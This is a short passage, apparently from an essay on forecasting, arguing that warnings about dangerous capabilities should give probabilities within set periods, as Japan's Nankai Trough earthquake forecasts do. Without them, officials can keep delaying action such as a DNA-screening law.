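The harm from an undated warning is harder to see, because the warning has no date by which it can be proved wrong. It gives an official with a limited budget no reason to act this year instead of next, so she can delay again each year. In the invented example, if the early forecast is right, each year of delay on the vaccine factories saves $1 billion but loses $2 billion of expected benefit.

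Forecasters can reduce both problems by publishing the probability that a capability will appear within each of several periods, as the Japanese government does for earthquakes in the Nankai Trough. A 15 percent chance within three years is enough to justify starting work on the DNA-screening law, and the forecast would not be counted as wrong if the capability had not appeared by then.
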